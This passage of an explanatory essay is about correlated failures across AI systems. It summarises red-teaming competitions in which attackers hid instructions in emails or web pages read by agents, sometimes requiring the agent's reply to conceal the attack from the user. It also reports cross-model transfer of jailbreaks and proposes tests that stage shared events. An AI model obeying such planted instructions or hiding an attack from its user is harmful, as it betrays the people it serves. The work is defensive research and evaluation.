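| Network loss only | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Both together | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Flood | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.325 |

The total has hardly changed, because the higher risk from the combination almost exactly offsets the double counting. But the failures may be much worse. Suppose no single shock stops more than four-fifths of the fleet, but the combination does so half the time. The city would then have such a failure once every 20 years, while a tester who simulated each shock separately would conclude that it could never happen. Testers should therefore record the whole range of outcomes, not just how often the fleet crosses one threshold. They also need records of which shocks struck on the same day, because separate yearly counts of power cuts and network failures don't show how often the two coincide.

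## Red teaming for one input that breaks many systems

A single piece of text can stop many AI systems at once, as a power cut or flood can, if many systems read it and all react badly. Red teams look for such text, but they usually score their results one model at a time. The standard score is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks on a model divided by the number of attempts. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) complain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models, that evaluations typically rely on this number alone and overlook whether an attack on one model also works on others.

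### One score for two very different results

Suppose a red team runs the same 100 tests on ten systems and records the results in a grid, with a row for each test and a column for each system. Each system fails five tests, so every column has a failure rate of 5% and the grid contains 50 failures. The failures could be scattered at random, or the same five tests could break all ten systems.

| Systems that a test breaks | Tests, if failures are scattered | Tests, if failures are shared |
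|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 95 |
| 1 | 31 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

A customer who uses one of these systems and keeps another as a backup would see both fail on about one test in 400 if the failures are scattered, and on one in 20 if they are shared. In the shared case, an attacker who knew one of the five tests could break every system by posting it where all of them would read it.

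Success rates come from the column totals. The row totals give a second measure, the share of systems each test breaks. The average share is 5% in both cases, so testers need to report how it varies, for example the largest share any test breaks and the number of tests that break at least half the systems. They should also weight the systems by how many people use them. If one system has 80% of the users, a test that breaks only that system affects four times as many people as a test that breaks all of the other nine.

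The second measure requires running every test on every system. In a public competition, people usually aim each attack at one model, so most combinations of attack and model stay untested until the organizers rerun the attacks on the other models.

### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Over a month, nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and worked in 44 simulated scenarios in areas such as finance and healthcare.

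More than 62,000 attempts, about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which gives an average of 12.7%. Neither figure shows whether the same attacks worked on several models.

The researchers therefore tried attacks designed for one model on the others. Attacks that had succeeded against the more robust models tended to work on many others, and models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. With only the requested action changed, one attack succeeded in at least a third of the scenarios on five models from Google, Cohere and Meta. Zou and colleagues concluded that different AI systems were at risk of "correlated failures".

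### A newer round with stronger models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition in which attackers had to hide their instructions in something the agent would read during its work, such as an email or a web page. This is called indirect prompt injection. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of the attack.

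In all, 464 people made 271,588 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. That rate is close to the 2025 figure, but it varied by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more.

| Model the attacks had beaten | How often they worked on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
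| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Only 44 of the rerun attacks had succeeded against Opus 4.5, but on average each of them also broke roughly six to eleven of the 14 other models. A customer who chose Opus 4.5 for its low attack success rate would have had a model that was hard to break, but any attack that did break it would have had about an even chance of breaking a backup from another company too. If this pattern continues, developers could make their models much more robust on average while the few attacks that still work become more likely to break all of them. Forty-four attacks are too few to establish such a trend, but researchers could test for it.

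The second measure also picks up templates that people reuse with small changes. One template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account by the US government center that helped analyze the data, suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses in how models in general follow instructions.

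Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have made attacks look more transferable. They also note that attackers saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, information that real attackers rarely have.

Attacks also sometimes failed when the researchers reran them on the model where they had first worked. Running each test once per system can therefore give the wrong figure for the share of systems an attack can break. If an attack works half the time on each of ten systems, trying it once on each will usually break about five, even though all ten are vulnerable. Testers should run each test many times and record a success rate for every cell of the grid.

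*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), a smaller study, comes closest to reporting the second measure directly. In it, 79 of 100 harmful requests succeeded against at least eight of ten models, and 19 succeeded against all ten. However, the attacks were multi-turn conversations, so the models probably did not all receive the same input.

Gray Swan held further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its largest round yet offered $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan released new scenarios for it until 2 November (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

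### How different two models need to be

Competitions compare commercial models that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show which differences protect against a shared failure. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models to separate some of these differences. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then teach it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests (post-training). The researchers gave each model 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past post-training, and collected 20 responses to each. They then calculated how closely each pair of models matched in which jailbreaks worked on them.

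| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

In a search for inputs that break many systems, two products built on the same pretrained model are almost the same system, even if they were post-trained separately. Pretraining a new model from scratch on the same data produces most of the achievable difference, and changing the data as well adds little.

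Even training a model in a separate run protects it less than the correlations suggest. Chang and colleagues tried the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model on another model trained separately on the same data. The prompts worked only about 7% less often, and about 8% less often when the data differed too. So the ranking of attacks changes between models, but the strongest attacks still work on most models. All 150 models were tiny by current standards and had the same architecture and safety data, so rival commercial models may differ more from each other.

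The experiment also supports using shared errors to find undisclosed dependencies. A random set of 50 prompts was enough to match a model to another from the same pretraining run 98% of the time, with 75 runs to choose from.

### Forecasting the worst query in a million

A test with 1,000 queries can miss a failure that occurs once in a million queries, even though it will occur every day in a popular chatbot. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small sample.

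A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability p of producing a bad answer. For most queries p is tiny, and a single run would show nothing. The researchers calculate p for each query in the sample, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular bad answer or by asking the query many times. They convert p into a score,

−ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. In many kinds of data, the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to the number of queries they expect in real use.

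For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.034% and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.25%. The value of −ln p falls from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst one | Chance that it produces a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 0.034% |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.4% |
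| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 8.0% |

A developer who saw no bad answers in a test of 1,000 queries could still learn that a million queries would probably include one that gets a bad answer about one time in twelve.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

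The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. The method is still useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but a developer shouldn't rely on a single forecast.

### Why a common shock breaks the forecast

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes future queries come from the same mix as the sample. They note that a developer can make the sample more realistic by collecting queries in a small public trial, but that this "does not handle temporal shifts".

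Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells one in ten people who ask that it is safe to heat a room with a charcoal grill, which can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. On an ordinary day, if one query in 100,000 is about this, a million queries would include about ten such questions and produce about one dangerous answer. During a winter blackout, one query in 20 might be about this, and a million queries would produce about 5,000 dangerous answers.

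A sample of 1,000 ordinary queries has only a 1% chance of including a question about grills. But a larger sample would not solve the problem, because a developer could forecast perfectly that the worst query in a million fails 10% of the time and still not know that 50,000 queries could be that bad on the same day.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among n queries, which is

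1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This formula treats each answer as an independent draw. If 1,000 answers each have a 1% chance of being wrong, it gives near certainty that at least one is wrong, and the expected number of wrong answers is ten. But if 1,000 people ask the same question during an emergency, and the service saves time by storing one answer and sending it to everyone, there is a 99% chance that no one gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all 1,000 people do.

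Testers can partly fix the method by basing the sample on the shock itself. They could write 1,000 queries that people might send during a winter blackout and extrapolate from those. The result would apply only to blackouts, and only if the invented queries resembled real ones. Jones and colleagues also suggest updating forecasts from live traffic. The forecasts would then adapt to a change in the mix of queries, but too late for the first people affected.

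### Red teaming with events

A hostile prompt is only one kind of input that many systems can receive at once. Testers can also stage an event that changes what all the systems read or use, without trying to trick any of them. Four examples are:

| Event | What the testers change | A failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| False item | A shared news feed reports a product recall that never happened | Agents cancel orders without checking another source |
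| Failed tool | A medical records service returns an empty allergy list instead of an error | Agents tell doctors that patients have no allergies |
| Wrong clock | A shared time service runs a day fast | Agents treat tomorrow's deadlines as missed and withdraw applications |
| Surge | An airline cancels a flight, and 1,000 passengers ask their agents to rebook | Agents all request the same seats and keep retrying |

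Making the tool fail is a form of fault injection, except that the testers check what the agents decide as well as whether the software keeps running. An agent that stops and asks for help passes, even though it hasn't finished its task.

Testing one agent would not reveal the problem with the surge. If the next flight has 40 free seats, a single agent can book one. When 1,000 agents try together, 960 fail. If those agents keep moving on to the next flight, and each flight has 40 free seats, the last passengers get seats on the 25th flight. Using agents from ten different companies might not help, because taking the earliest flight is a sensible choice for each passenger.

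Published work has tested parts of this approach. In the 2025 competition, attacks planted in material the agents read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of attack often had different goals, but it suggests that testers should pay close attention to shared reading material. However, the planted items contained hostile instructions, and each attempt involved only one agent. The market experiment by MIT and Harvard researchers showed the same false comments to every AI trader, but each market contained only one family of models. NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots on the same false claims, but the chatbots only had to answer questions. None of these exercises put agents from several companies through the same event while they were free to act.

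To do that, testers could build a closed copy of the agents' environment, with its own news feed, tools and clock, so that a false report could not mislead the public. They would run perhaps 20 agents on each of ten systems, give them different jobs, and stage the event without warning. They could reuse the grid from the earlier example, with events as rows instead of prompts. Each cell would hold the share of a system's agents that failed.

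Every event also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a genuine recall with the same wording. Otherwise, an agent that ignored all news would get a perfect score. Testing 200 agents on one event counts as one trial, just as observing a fleet on a single day does. If ten varied events cause no shared failure, the chance that a similar event would cause one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

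### Do red teams keep repeating themselves?

One objection to human red teams is that they try ideas they already know. Xu and colleagues find that most attacks depend on human-designed strategies, which often reuse fixed patterns. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, five attack families worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those families each came from a single person. Such people may also be getting rarer. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models, because the work has become more technical.

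Many failed attacks are less reassuring when they repeat the same few ideas. After 6,000 attempts to hijack one AI assistant failed in a public challenge, Willison (2026) warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate for similar attempts below one in 2,000. If they were variations on 20 ideas, they would be closer to 20 trials, and the bound would rise to about one in seven.

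Automated attackers also repeat themselves. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that learn to attack a model so that developers can retrain it to resist the attacks. The first program succeeded on 68.75% of its practice tasks and the second on 33.39%. The first found 7,132 working attacks and the second 4,282, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). Yet the model retrained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, failing on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other. *PIPETTE* attributes this partly to the programs' tendency to reword a few successful strategies. The test was small, but the larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons.

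Human knowledge still helps guide automated searches. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a search guided by experts found about ten times as many broadly effective jailbreaks as a random search on the models where any were found. Neither search found one on the latest Claude and GPT models. "Broadly effective" means that a jailbreak worked on more than 75% of attempts in at least one area of misuse, not that it worked on several models.

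A familiar idea can also matter more for shared failure than an original one, because real attackers know it too, and a familiar idea that breaks ten systems is more urgent than a clever new one that breaks a single system. The objection is stronger for events, because people tend to imagine the last crisis they lived through.

Organizers could reduce repetition by changing what they pay for. The 2025 competition awarded prizes for the total number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. A prize for each new kind of attack, multiplied by the number of systems that one unchanged input breaks, would give people a reason to look for shared failures. Similarly, He and colleagues give their attacking program an extra reward for strategies that differ from those it has already found.

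Such prizes would also produce attacks that could do great damage if they leaked. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, none of which worked on any of the closed commercial models, and gave the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Organizers of a competition for the widest attacks would need to take at least the same precautions and warn all the affected companies at the same time.

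Testers can get ideas for events from the engineers who run the systems. Their logs record late clocks, empty replies and sudden queues that did little harm because they were brief or affected few customers. A red team could apply each of these incidents to every system at once and make it last for a day.
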